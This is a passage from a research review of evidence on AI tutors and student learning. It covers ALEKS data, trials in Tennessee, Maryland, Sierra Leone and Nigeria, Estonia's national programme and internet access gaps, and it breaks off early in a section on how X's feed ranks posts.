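Rismanchian and colleagues studied unsupervised students through ten years of records from ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics platform. McGraw Hill makes ALEKS and employs most of the researchers. Some ALEKS exercises are word problems that a student can paste into a chatbot. Others require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems. By autumn 2025, this relative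 time had fallen 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among middle school students. Ten-year-olds showed no detectable change.

The relative drop in time spent on word problems disappeared in supervised placement tests, which suggests that students had not simply become faster at them. They also seem to have learned less. On questions that the software assigned at random in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. That would lower a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the same calculation gave an 85 per cent rise in the odds.

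The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the estimate for supervised tests is imprecise (the interval runs from a 2 to a 44 per cent drop in the odds). The study time and test result figures also come from different sets of ALEKS data. Still, it is hard to think of a change in curriculum or intake that would make students worse at one kind of problem when supervised and better at the same kind when unsupervised.

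These losses are compatible with the gains that Contractor and Reyes found. Their paper separates AI's effect on how long a student studies from its effect on how much she learns per minute. They held study time fixed. A student who finished her essay early had to wait until the hour was nearly over, and she earned more money if she did well. A student who does ALEKS homework with a chatbot can finish early and do something else. AI could therefore increase how much she learns per minute but reduce how much she learns overall, because she studies for less time.

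A trial at the University of Maryland is harder to explain. The university had developed an assistant that answers questions from a course's own materials, including lecture recordings, and planned to offer it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025 the researcher Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, which ranged from English to biology (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In those courses, final grades were lower and students were much less active on the course website. The effects were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university. *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the university's summary for its teaching staff, reports that the losses appeared even among students who had access to the assistant but did not use it.

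An assistant cannot mislead students who never open it, but perhaps professors who had it changed how they taught, or classmates stopped asking questions in places where others could read the answers. Chance may also have played a part, since with only 15 professors on each side, a few strict graders could affect the result. Final grades are a weaker measure than a supervised exam, because they can include coursework that students in either group could do with another chatbot. The result is a reason for caution about adding an assistant to a course, but it is much weaker evidence of what a student learns from using one.

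### The spread across studies

Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, pool experiments on generative AI and mathematics learning and update their analysis every two months, partly because a conventional review can stay in circulation after its errors come to light. In April 2026, for example, a journal retracted one of the most cited reviews of ChatGPT and learning, almost a year after other researchers reanalysed its data and found substantial publication bias.

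The November 2026 version of *LLAMA LIMA* covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect is 0.52 SD (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 0.72), but the studies differ so much that this is a poor guide to any one classroom. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects between studies is 0.42, so if they follow a bell curve, about one in nine is negative.

The estimate depends heavily on what the AI was added to or replaced.

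| Role of the AI | Studies | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to teaching (both groups had a teacher) | 27 | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Used alone (neither group had a teacher) | 8 | 0.21 | −0.11 to 0.55 |
| Replaced the teacher (only the comparison group had one) | 4 | 0.09 | −0.35 to 0.52 |

The effect of 0.09 in the last row means that students with AI did about as well as students with a teacher. Northcutt and colleagues found roughly the same for tutoring. But the 0.09 estimate is based on four studies, and its interval is wide enough to include a substantial loss for students with AI.

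Strohmaier and colleagues also found larger effects in studies where students used AI for longer. The estimated effect is 0.39 SD for one hour of use and rises by 0.14 SD each time the hours double. They tested each study characteristic separately, so other differences between the shorter and longer studies may explain some of this increase.

An average gain of 0.52 SD is probably too optimistic for a school system. The studies have about 160 participants each, and only three of them tested students after a delay. Individually randomised trials gave a lower estimate (0.35 SD) than the rest, though the evidence for a difference is weak. Gains have been much smaller in the largest trials in ordinary schools.

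### Why access often does not become learning

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one of those trials, which ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, they spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, a free learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other year groups kept their usual sessions, in which teachers often used other practice software. The pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part for a full year.

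Those gains are about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. The message records from the second year suggest why. Almost every pupil (96 per cent) tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

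Younger children used a reading tutor even less. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two trials in American elementary schools where more than 80 per cent of pupils were poor, one with 174 children in after-school programmes and the other with 181 children during the school day. They randomly assigned children to use an AI literacy platform either alone or in small groups with a helper, who encouraged them and solved technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were programme staff in one district and older pupils in the other.

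Both groups were supposed to have two half-hour sessions a week. Of the children left to work alone, 39 per cent in one district and 47 per cent in the other never used the platform. This group averaged two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, while the provider says pupils need half an hour a week to start benefiting. Human support added one minute a week in the first district and a little over four in the second. Children with a supporter read 71 to 80 per cent more stories, but the children working alone read very few, and the support did not improve reading scores.

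These results don't show that the platform cannot teach reading. Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that the children never came close to using it enough to find out. The trials also had no group without the platform, because they compared using it with and without a supporter.

Education researchers call the general pattern the *five-percent problem*, a label from a 2024 article by Laurence Holt. A program may work well for students who use it as its makers recommend, but as a rule of thumb only about 5 per cent do. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.30 SD and 5 per cent of students use it, the average gain among all students offered it is 0.015 SD, too small for a school to notice.

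A company that reports results only for its regular users has a selection problem, since those students may be keener or better prepared than the rest. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of an AI science tutor for GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Each extra question a pupil answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test, after adjusting for earlier attainment. When the analysis included only pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions, the tutor's apparent effect grew with each higher threshold. The paper does not treat these results as proof that more use causes more learning, because motivated pupils would produce the same pattern.

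The same caution applies to Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, could use in 2025–26. Barshay reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's end-of-year test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The comparison was not randomised, so the regular users might have done better anyway. The uptake figures are more informative. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, a high share for educational software, but only 6 per cent used it for the half-hour a week that researchers more often recommend.

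### Motivation, time and adult support

In the capability approach, an AI tutor is a resource, and students must use it before they can convert it into learning. The figures above don't show whether children who never logged on lacked the capability to use the tutor or had it and chose something else. Robinson and colleagues do not know why the children stayed away. Some may have found the platform dull, and some teachers may have given them other work that was just as useful. But a six-year-old whose teacher never opens the program has not chosen to go without it.

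Motivation is a conversion factor that schools can influence but not supply. In the Tennessee schools, Khan Academy was free, the sessions were compulsory, a teacher was present and Khanmigo was one click away, yet most pupils who were stuck didn't ask it for help. Some may not have known how to ask. Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggled to put their confusion into a question, and that for most of them the tutor was "a non-event". In 2026 the organisation redesigned the program so that Khanmigo starts the conversation during practice. Goblins may have made asking easier by letting pupils speak aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher.

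How much time students have also matters. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports a trial in which some students in an introductory marketing course got a tutor that drew on the course materials. The tutor made no significant difference to their results. Students with jobs used it less than those without, although tutors available at all hours are often presented as a help to people who work during the day. Students who attended in person used it more than those who didn't. Experience with AI was not significantly related to use.

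Even compulsory time can disappear. Oreopoulos and Low describe sessions that schools shortened, moved or cancelled for assemblies, tests and staff absences.

Adult support is the factor that researchers have tested most directly. Robinson and colleagues found a small effect. By contrast, *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) reports that when human tutors joined students who were already practising on the adaptive platform IXL, the students' time on task rose by 31 per cent and the number of skills in which they became proficient rose by 42 per cent. These students had averaged about five hours on the platform beforehand, so the tutors were adding to an existing habit. The study compared the same students before and after, and IXL itself measured the skills, so part of the improvement may have had other causes.

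Besides keeping children on the software, human support seems to help them learn more from it. *LLAMA LIMA* estimates an effect of 0.41 SD when students use AI individually and 0.92 SD when a teacher leads the whole class in using it, though the second figure comes from only eight studies. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief for schools from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, concludes that AI-led tutoring does not yet have the evidence behind it that intensive human tutoring has. It adds that the effect of AI-led tutoring depends as much on how teachers and parents build it into a child's routine as on the software.

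### The tool's design or the student's use of it

One explanation for the mixed results is that tutors that withhold answers make students think, while ordinary chatbots let them avoid it. The trial by Bastani and colleagues fits this explanation well, since the version that gave hints removed the harm. The trial by Li and colleagues also seems to fit at first sight. They asked instructors in 55 university classes at 19 institutions, mostly in applied mathematics and business analytics, to design AI tools for their own students, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which a term later. Some instructors built Socratic coaches, and others built exam practice or simulated clients for students to interview. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem before giving an answer.

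Li and colleagues found that scores on exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and supervised, rose by 0.26 SD when they compared classes and by 0.32 SD when they compared students. Both intervals are wide, with lower ends close to zero. Use was uneven, and one instructor noted that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". The contrast with Maryland, where every chosen course got the same assistant, suggests that having the teacher shape the tool helps. But the trial was too small to show which designs worked, and an instructor who spends weeks building a tool for a course may also teach that course better.

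Other results count against the idea that withholding answers is what matters. Students learned more when Contractor and Reyes gave them unrestricted ChatGPT. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam that paid them according to their results. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who could use the tutor from the start did significantly better than those who had to read on their own first. Khanmigo withheld answers from pupils in Tennessee, but it produced no visible gain beyond that from the practice itself.

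The other explanation is that some students use the tool to learn and others use it to do their work. Contractor and Reyes read the conversation logs and classed 61 per cent of AI users as working with the tool, mainly by asking it to explain things. Another 9 per cent had it do the work for them, and 27 per cent did both. Graders scored the first essays of students who delegated above essays written without AI. A week later, when students had to write on their own, those who had delegated had lost this advantage, while those who had used ChatGPT as a tutor still scored above the comparison group.

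This pattern is what one would expect if how students use the AI determines how much they learn, but the evidence is thin. In an experiment of this size, the 9 per cent of AI users who delegated are fewer than ten people. They also chose to delegate, and students who do so may care less about carbon capture to begin with. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues cite a study of programming classes, with the same weakness, in which learning was associated with asking for explanations but not with asking for solutions.

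The experiment by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues comes closest to testing the two explanations together, because it randomised both the AI tutor and the rule for when pupils could move on. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district spent one mathematics lesson on a practice platform called NUMI, some with an AI tutor that avoided giving answers and the others without it. In each group, some pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, like the gate in a knowledge-tracing system, while the others could move on after one attempt. About a week later, everyone took a short test.

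The three-in-a-row rule alone led pupils to attempt between four and five more questions in the first exercise, with no clear gain on the later test. The AI tutor alone added more than a minute and a half to each question, though pupils recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. The best sign of learning came from combining the two. Under the rule, pupils with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the material from the first exercise than pupils without it. That difference is marginally significant and comes from a single lesson. The researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that the rule gives pupils a reason to understand the tutor's explanations, because getting the answer to one problem doesn't help them when they must solve the next one themselves.

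A tutor's design is partly meant to change what students do, so design and use can both explain how much students learn. Teachers can't judge whether a tutor changes what students do from the quality of its messages alone. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course, together with an AI tutor's comments on them. The course had used a different tutor in each of two terms. How students acted on the comments differed substantially between the two tutors, and ratings of the comments' teaching quality did not capture this difference.

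Students' incentives seem to matter at least as much. In the experiments by Contractor and Reyes and by Fischer and colleagues, students knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on it, whereas with homework the goal is often just to finish. This would explain why unrestricted chatbots can help in an experiment, while students working unsupervised study for less time and get worse results.

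### Who gains

Offering every student the same tutor can widen the gap between them even if nobody is worse off. Among the children left to work alone in the trials by Robinson and colleagues, those who used the platform were more likely to have high scores already and less likely to receive special education. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research on Khan Academy in which weaker students also seemed to learn less from each hour of practice. Students who are behind may therefore practise less and also learn less from the practice they do.

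Any harm may also be unequal. The Maryland losses were larger for first-generation students, who may have less help at home in judging when an assistant is a poor substitute for a lecture or study group. In ALEKS the change was greatest in high school and college, where students have the most freedom to use a chatbot unobserved. *LLAMA LIMA* reports a similar age pattern, estimating 0.83 SD for primary pupils and 0.33 SD for secondary pupils, though from only about a dozen studies at each level.

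The evidence on which students within a class benefit is unstable. In a March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes reported that the gains were concentrated among middle-performing students, but this finding is missing from the abstract of their October version. Few other researchers have studied the question. Only three of the 37 studies in *LLAMA LIMA* assessed students' general abilities beforehand, and none assessed how familiar students were with AI.

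Goblins is a partial exception to the usual pattern of uptake. Barshay reports that it appeared to reach some pupils who are often hard to engage, including English learners and pupils with disabilities. The tutor could speak Spanish and six other languages, pupils could talk to it when typing was difficult, and teachers decided who got which problems. Any of these features might explain the result. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial.

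## Can remote learning with AI overcome distance?

Remote learning, one of Ratti and Graves's examples, can only help the pupils it reaches. A language model needs no housing or travel allowance, and it could teach a girl of fourteen whose village school has no qualified mathematics teacher as easily as a pupil in the capital. But first she needs electricity, a device and a connection her family can afford. The company behind the tutor must offer it in her country and to people of her age, the model must handle a language she reads well, and usually an adult must set aside time for her to use it. Each of these is a conversion factor, and more of one can't make up for the lack of another, so a better model won't help her if she has no device.

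### What a pupil needs before the first lesson

UNESCO's 2023 *Global Education Monitoring Report* estimated that one in four primary schools worldwide had no electricity.

Devices and connections are also much scarcer in poor countries, a gap that global averages don't show. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, now use the internet, up from 74 per cent a year earlier.

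| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Mobile data per subscription each month | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Worldwide, 82 per cent of people in towns and cities use the internet, compared with 63 per cent in the countryside. Lack of network coverage explains little of this gap. About 97 per cent of the world's population lives within range of at least a 3G network, while 24 per cent is offline, so at most one in eight offline people lives out of range.

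Price is a more common obstacle. A UN commission set a target for basic broadband to cost no more than 2 per cent of average income by 2025. The median price of a mobile data plan is now 1.2 per cent of average income worldwide, but 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries. In low-income economies, ITU (2025) reported that 5 GB of mobile data cost more than 10 per cent of average monthly income in nine countries out of ten, and about 20 per cent for the poorest 40 per cent of earners. Fixed lines, where people in low-income countries could get them, cost over a quarter of average income (ITU, 2025).

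A pupil with no internet at home might use it at school, but about half of the world's roughly six million schools are offline, according to Giga, a UNICEF and ITU project to connect them.

A tutor that works by text needs much less data than video lessons. The words in an hour of typed conversation take up well under a megabyte, whereas an hour of low-resolution video uses several hundred megabytes. Someone on the low-income average of 3.4 GB a month would use it up after perhaps five to ten hours of video lessons, but could chat with a text tutor every day. Rori, the mathematics tutor described earlier, works over WhatsApp and needs very little data.

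Companies also decide where and to whom they offer a service. The first governments to join OpenAI's national education programme were those of Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago and the United Arab Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Education for Countries programme signals OpenAI push into public education policy*. None of these is a low-income country. Use is uneven too, even where anyone can sign up. Singapore's use of Anthropic's Claude models was about 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict, and Nigeria's about a fifth, according to figures Anthropic published in September 2025.

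Language can also be a barrier. In 2024 David Adelani and colleagues tested 16 language models on *IrokoBench*, a set of questions and mathematics problems translated by people into 17 African languages. The models did much worse in those languages than in English or French. Today's models are far stronger, so the gap has probably shrunk, though perhaps least for languages with little written material to train on. Governments can require learning tools to use a particular language, even one with few speakers. Estonian has only about a million, but the learning app that Estonia gives its upper secondary pupils replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, according to Apolitical, an information service for public officials.

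### Teaching at a distance before AI tutors

Governments ran the largest test of remote learning in 2020 and 2021, when they closed schools to slow the spread of Covid-19. The Netherlands should have been close to a best case, because its schools closed for only eight weeks, it funds them fairly equally, and a larger share of its households had broadband than in any other country. Even so, Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen found in *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) that primary pupils fell 0.08 standard deviations behind earlier year groups. That is about a fifth of a school year, roughly the length of the closure, so on average pupils had learned little or nothing at home. Losses were up to 60 per cent larger among children whose parents had less education.

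Two years later, Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Engzell pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and estimated an average learning loss of 0.14 standard deviations, about a third of a school year. They found no usable studies from low-income countries, where internet connections were worst. In 2020, UNICEF and ITU had estimated that two-thirds of the world's school-age children had no internet at home.

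The closures don't show the effect of distance alone, because families were also coping with illness, lost income and isolation, and teachers had a few days to move their lessons online. Programmes designed for distance learning have done better.

The largest remote-learning programme began in China in the early 2000s, when the government started sending lectures by well-qualified urban teachers to rural schools by satellite. It eventually reached more than 100 million pupils. Nicola Bianchi, Yi Lu and Hong Song compared people according to whether the programme had reached their area while they were still at school. Those it had reached did better academically and in the labour market and used computers more, with effects still visible up to ten years later. The study was not randomised, and areas that got the equipment early may have differed in other ways. But it is rare evidence that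 remote lessons can change what people are able to do as adults.

Jamie Johnston and Christopher Ksoll ran a randomised trial of a similar idea in Ghana. Teachers in a studio in Accra gave live, interactive mathematics and English lessons over satellite to classes in 70 rural primary schools. After two years the pupils were ahead of those in 77 comparison schools in numeracy and basic literacy. Attendance and time on task had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that the pupils got better teaching in the same hours. The trial is close to a direct test of whether remote teaching can solve the problem the girl in the village has, and the lessons used no AI.

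Much simpler equipment can also work. During the closures in Botswana, Noam Angrist, Peter Bergman and Moitshepi Matsheng randomly assigned families to receive either weekly text messages with arithmetic problems or the messages plus a weekly phone call in which an instructor worked through the problems with parent and child. The messages alone had no effect on average. With the calls, children gained 0.12 SD. Angrist and a larger team then repeated the experiment in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda, and phone tutorials raised scores by 0.30 to 0.35 SD on average. Government teachers did about as well as instructors from charities.

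Any phone can receive such a call, so the instructor mattered more here than the connection. The instructor also started each lesson by calling the family, whereas pupils in Tennessee had to start the exchange with Khanmigo themselves.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Fab AI, an education organisation, led the evaluation. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini in which the model mostly responds with guiding questions and seldom gives the answer. These classes used it in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, while the others had their usual lessons.

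Teachers ran every session. They set the objective, wrote the pupils' starting prompts, and paired pupils at a shared tablet or computer, where one typed while the other took notes and helped think. Each lesson ended with a class discussion.

The classes with Gemini finished 0.258 SD ahead (95 per cent interval 0.027 to 0.488). Extra teaching time can't explain this, because the sessions replaced ordinary mathematics lessons. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini, which is reassuring because Gemini's maker helped to run the trial.

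The estimate is still fragile. By chance, the classes with Gemini had started 0.17 SD behind, and without an adjustment for starting scores their lead was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. When Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered the trial reported in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, they expected an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.257 SD. The standard error turned out to be 0.115, so the effect would have to be about 0.32 SD for the same chance of detection.

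Google has mostly publicised this result in years of learning rather than standard deviations. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. Dividing the gain in SD by the gain in years shows that a typical year of learning in low- and middle-income countries is equated with only 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The number of years therefore depends as much on how little pupils there usually learn in a year as on how much these pupils learned in a term.

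Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The gain was 0.25 SD for pupils with an average starting score, and it grew by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation above that. Assuming a linear relationship, pupils one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, and those one standard deviation below gained about 0.06 SD. The researchers say this pattern is common in educational technology and that they want weaker pupils to gain most instead.

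The difference between the two grades was larger still. In grade 8 the gain was about 0.35 SD, and in grade 7 the pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than the others, by 0.08 SD. That loss is nominally statistically significant, but grade 7 had only 16 classes, and standard errors tend to be too small with so few. It is safer to conclude that the average gain came entirely from grade 8 and that the trial found no evidence of a benefit in grade 7. Google's announcement mentions the gap by prior skill but not the one by grade.

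Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading is one thing holding back pupils who start behind, but their data give this little support. They tested English reading at the start, because pupils had to read what Gemini wrote. The gain from Gemini was about the same for weaker and stronger readers, and similar even for pupils who could barely read English. Perhaps working in pairs helped, since a poor reader could sit beside a better one. Reading levels were also low throughout, and this lack of variation makes a difference harder to detect.

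The researchers had asked for 12 hours of use and were surprised that 69 per cent of pupils reached that, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 5 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gemini was part of the timetable in Sierra Leone and the teacher, not the pupils, decided when to use it. The researchers also counted hours mainly from attendance records, so a pupil who sat in the room while her partner typed counted as a user. Still, scheduling a tool into lessons that pupils already attend seems to get it used much more than handing out logins.

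EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, stationed a monitor at each of the 12 schools for the whole trial to charge the tablets, prepare them before lessons and fix technical problems. A ministry that wanted the same result across the country would have to find people to do this work, or accept that some lessons would start with uncharged tablets.

### Copilot in Nigeria

The World Bank had run an earlier trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school programme in nine public schools, where pupils of about 15 practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs for 12 sessions of 90 minutes. Teachers gave them an opening prompt and walked round to keep them on task, but did not teach.

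The researchers invited every first-year pupil, 52 per cent of those eligible asked to join, and a lottery decided who got a place. Lottery winners scored 0.31 SD higher than losers on the final test, and 0.24 SD higher on its English questions. The test also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, which the sessions were bound to improve. The 0.21 SD gain on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, is more convincing.

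Unlike the pupils in Sierra Leone, these pupils got 18 hours of English on top of their normal lessons, spread over twelve sessions. The comparison group got no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the added time spent on English in a supervised room. A group that spent those hours with a teacher and textbooks would have separated the two, but the trial didn't include one.

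Many pupils also missed the final test. Of the 657 who won a place in the lottery, 422 took the test (64 per cent), compared with 337 of the 671 who lost (50 per cent). If the missing pupils in the two groups differed, the comparison is biased. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing, and it stayed positive. Without one large school, the effect on the final test falls to 0.16 SD and is only marginally significant.

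The paper forecasts that a full school year of such sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. This assumes that every additional session adds as much as the last, a pattern the researchers observed over only 12 sessions. Hardly any school programme has produced gains that large, and the forecast deserves little weight.

As in Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more, and so did those from better-off families. Many poorer pupils had rarely used a computer before, which may have slowed them down. The first few sessions seemed to have little effect on anyone while pupils learned to use the tool, and many had trouble creating an account. The poorer pupils lacked a personal conversion factor, familiarity with computers, that richer children had picked up at home.

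### What the trials say about distance

Neither trial tested whether AI can reach pupils who are cut off. Benin City has well over a million inhabitants, and the World Bank chose schools there that already had computer labs. The internet came through routers and mobile signals. Power and internet cuts were common, but pupils could use the chatbot in most sessions. In both trials, pupils were already at school, with a device, a connection and a teacher who expected them to use it. The researchers set out to measure what pupils gain under those conditions, which is a sensible first step.

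The answer is encouraging for schools that have teachers but too few well-trained ones. Many schools have this second kind of distance, between pupils and anyone who knows the subject well. In the Sierra Leone focus groups, 12 teachers described learning from Gemini themselves, for instance new ways to explain fractions, so some of the benefit may have reached pupils through their teachers. Many teachers taught classes both with and without Gemini, so the benefit may also have reached the classes without it. In that case, the trial understates the gain.

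Where the other conditions fail, a good result widens the gap. If every connected school in the world got the Sierra Leone gain and every offline school got nothing, pupils in connected schools would move 0.26 SD further ahead of the rest. With half of schools offline, the average gain would be 0.13 SD. The strongest pupils in the connected schools would gain most.

Fab AI and Google have planned more trials, but the next one won't reveal much about isolated pupils either. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) describes a trial in India with about 100 classes in seven schools of the City Montessori School network, where pupils have Chromebooks and field staff are present every day. The registration, last updated in January 2026, gives no results. The trial also measures whether pupils get better at judging what they understand, which would matter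 a great deal to someone studying alone.

### National programmes

Estonia has gone further than most countries in putting AI tools into all its schools. It is small and well connected, so its AI Leap programme shows what can go wrong even when devices and networks are adequate. Every upper secondary teacher could use premium chatbots for free from August 2025, and pupils got access later.

Estonian teachers took up AI quickly. A 2024 study found that 47 per cent of them had never used it in their work, while 90 per cent of upper secondary pupils had already used it for learning. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that by spring 2026, 95 per cent of the nearly 800 teachers who answered an AI Leap survey had started using AI. Teachers who answer a survey about an AI programme are probably keener on AI than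 other teachers, so the true share may be lower.

Pupils have been slower to adopt it. By March 2026 there were 7,700 student accounts, and pupils used just under half of them in a given week, Apolitical reports. OpenAI, which supplies the underlying ChatGPT Edu service, puts its reach in Estonia at over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. The two student figures may count different things, such as active accounts and pupils entitled to one. Only 182 people rated the student app. They gave it 3.07 out of 5 on average, and its net promoter score (the percentage who would recommend it minus the percentage who would warn others off) was −27.5. These ratings appear in a report OpenAI published in November 2026, which a Korean developers' forum summarises in *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026).

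The differences between schools are striking for a country as small as Estonia. One participant in the student programme visited five upper secondary schools between February and April 2026 and interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), the biggest surprise was how much the schools differed, since in some of them people did not even know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few to show how common this is. Still, an Estonian teenager with a fast connection and a national licence can evidently get stuck on the same problems that took up the first weeks for pupils in Benin City.

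Nobody has yet reported what Estonian pupils have learned from the programme. OpenAI warns in its report that accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier can't block. Meanwhile, the programme expands across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems.

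### Adding to the local teacher or replacing one

The companies involved say that AI should support teachers. Ghahramani, who works at Google DeepMind, writes that the technology extends teachers' reach and does not replace them, and OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* says that teachers become more important as AI improves. The trials fit this view because the researchers designed them to include teachers, who led the lessons in Sierra Leone and supervised them in Nigeria. The researchers in Sierra Leone call the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's. Neither trial compared pupils who used the chatbot with a teacher to pupils who used it without one, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain without teachers.

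De Simone and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2040 African countries south of the Sahara will need 21 per cent more secondary school teachers per year. A ministry that can't fill a post in a remote district may settle for an AI tutor on a tablet without first testing whether it works. Whether that is good for the pupils depends on what teaching they would have had otherwise.

In a village where no one has taught mathematics for years, an AI tutor much worse than a good teacher could still let a girl study a subject she would otherwise miss. The best evidence for this comes from Ghana. In a trial there by Owen Henkel and colleagues, cited by De Simone and colleagues, some pupils had a phone for one hour a week to study mathematics on their own with an AI tutor over a messaging app. They improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils without the phone. The hour was set aside for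 them, whereas American children working alone with a reading tutor did not always have time set aside in practice.

An AI tutor has a different effect where a village already has a teacher and the ministry uses the tutor as a reason to cut the teacher's job. Students then have only the tutor to learn from, and no one in the room can explain things another way. The four studies in *LLAMA LIMA* that replaced a teacher with AI provide little evidence about what happens over several years. The satellite lessons in China don't show the effect of closing a post either, because urban lecturers took over only part of the teaching and the rural schools stayed open.

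A possible middle course is for a human tutor to phone a pupil once a week, which requires no computer lab, while an AI tutor could handle practice between calls. This would also suit poor countries' budgets. A World Bank text on the cost of AI in schools, reposted by eTrade for all, recommends that ministries keep upfront investment low and watch recurring costs. No trial described here has tested this combination.

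A school that depends on a remote tutor also depends on the company that runs it. Google replaced the model behind Gemini on 18 November 2025, six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, and pupils and teachers used whatever version they were given. This update did no visible harm, and the newer model was probably better. But if a later update goes badly, the price rises or the power fails, a class with its own teacher can carry on with chalk, while a class that has only the software to teach it mathematics has to wait until someone fixes the problem.

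## How do recommender systems and AI assistants decide which information people see?

The recommender system behind a social media feed learns about its user from every like, reply and pause, without the tests a tutoring system needs. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which half of American adults said they get at least some news from social media and a quarter called it their main source.

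### How a feed ranks posts

The best-documented example is the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes what happens when a user opens the feed. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and the rest from strangers whose posts match a model of her interests. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely she is to like, reply to or repost each one, among other actions. The software combines these predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. Before and after this step, it removes posts that are too old, that she has already seen or that other software has flagged as unsafe. Finally, it adds advertisements and suggestions of people to follow.

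The score is a weighted sum. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities of each action, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights the company gives them, then

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the company's judgment of how much each response is worth.

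In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a long view has a weight of 0.5. Only the weight of a reply changes.

| | Like | Reply | Long view | Score if a reply counts 15 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
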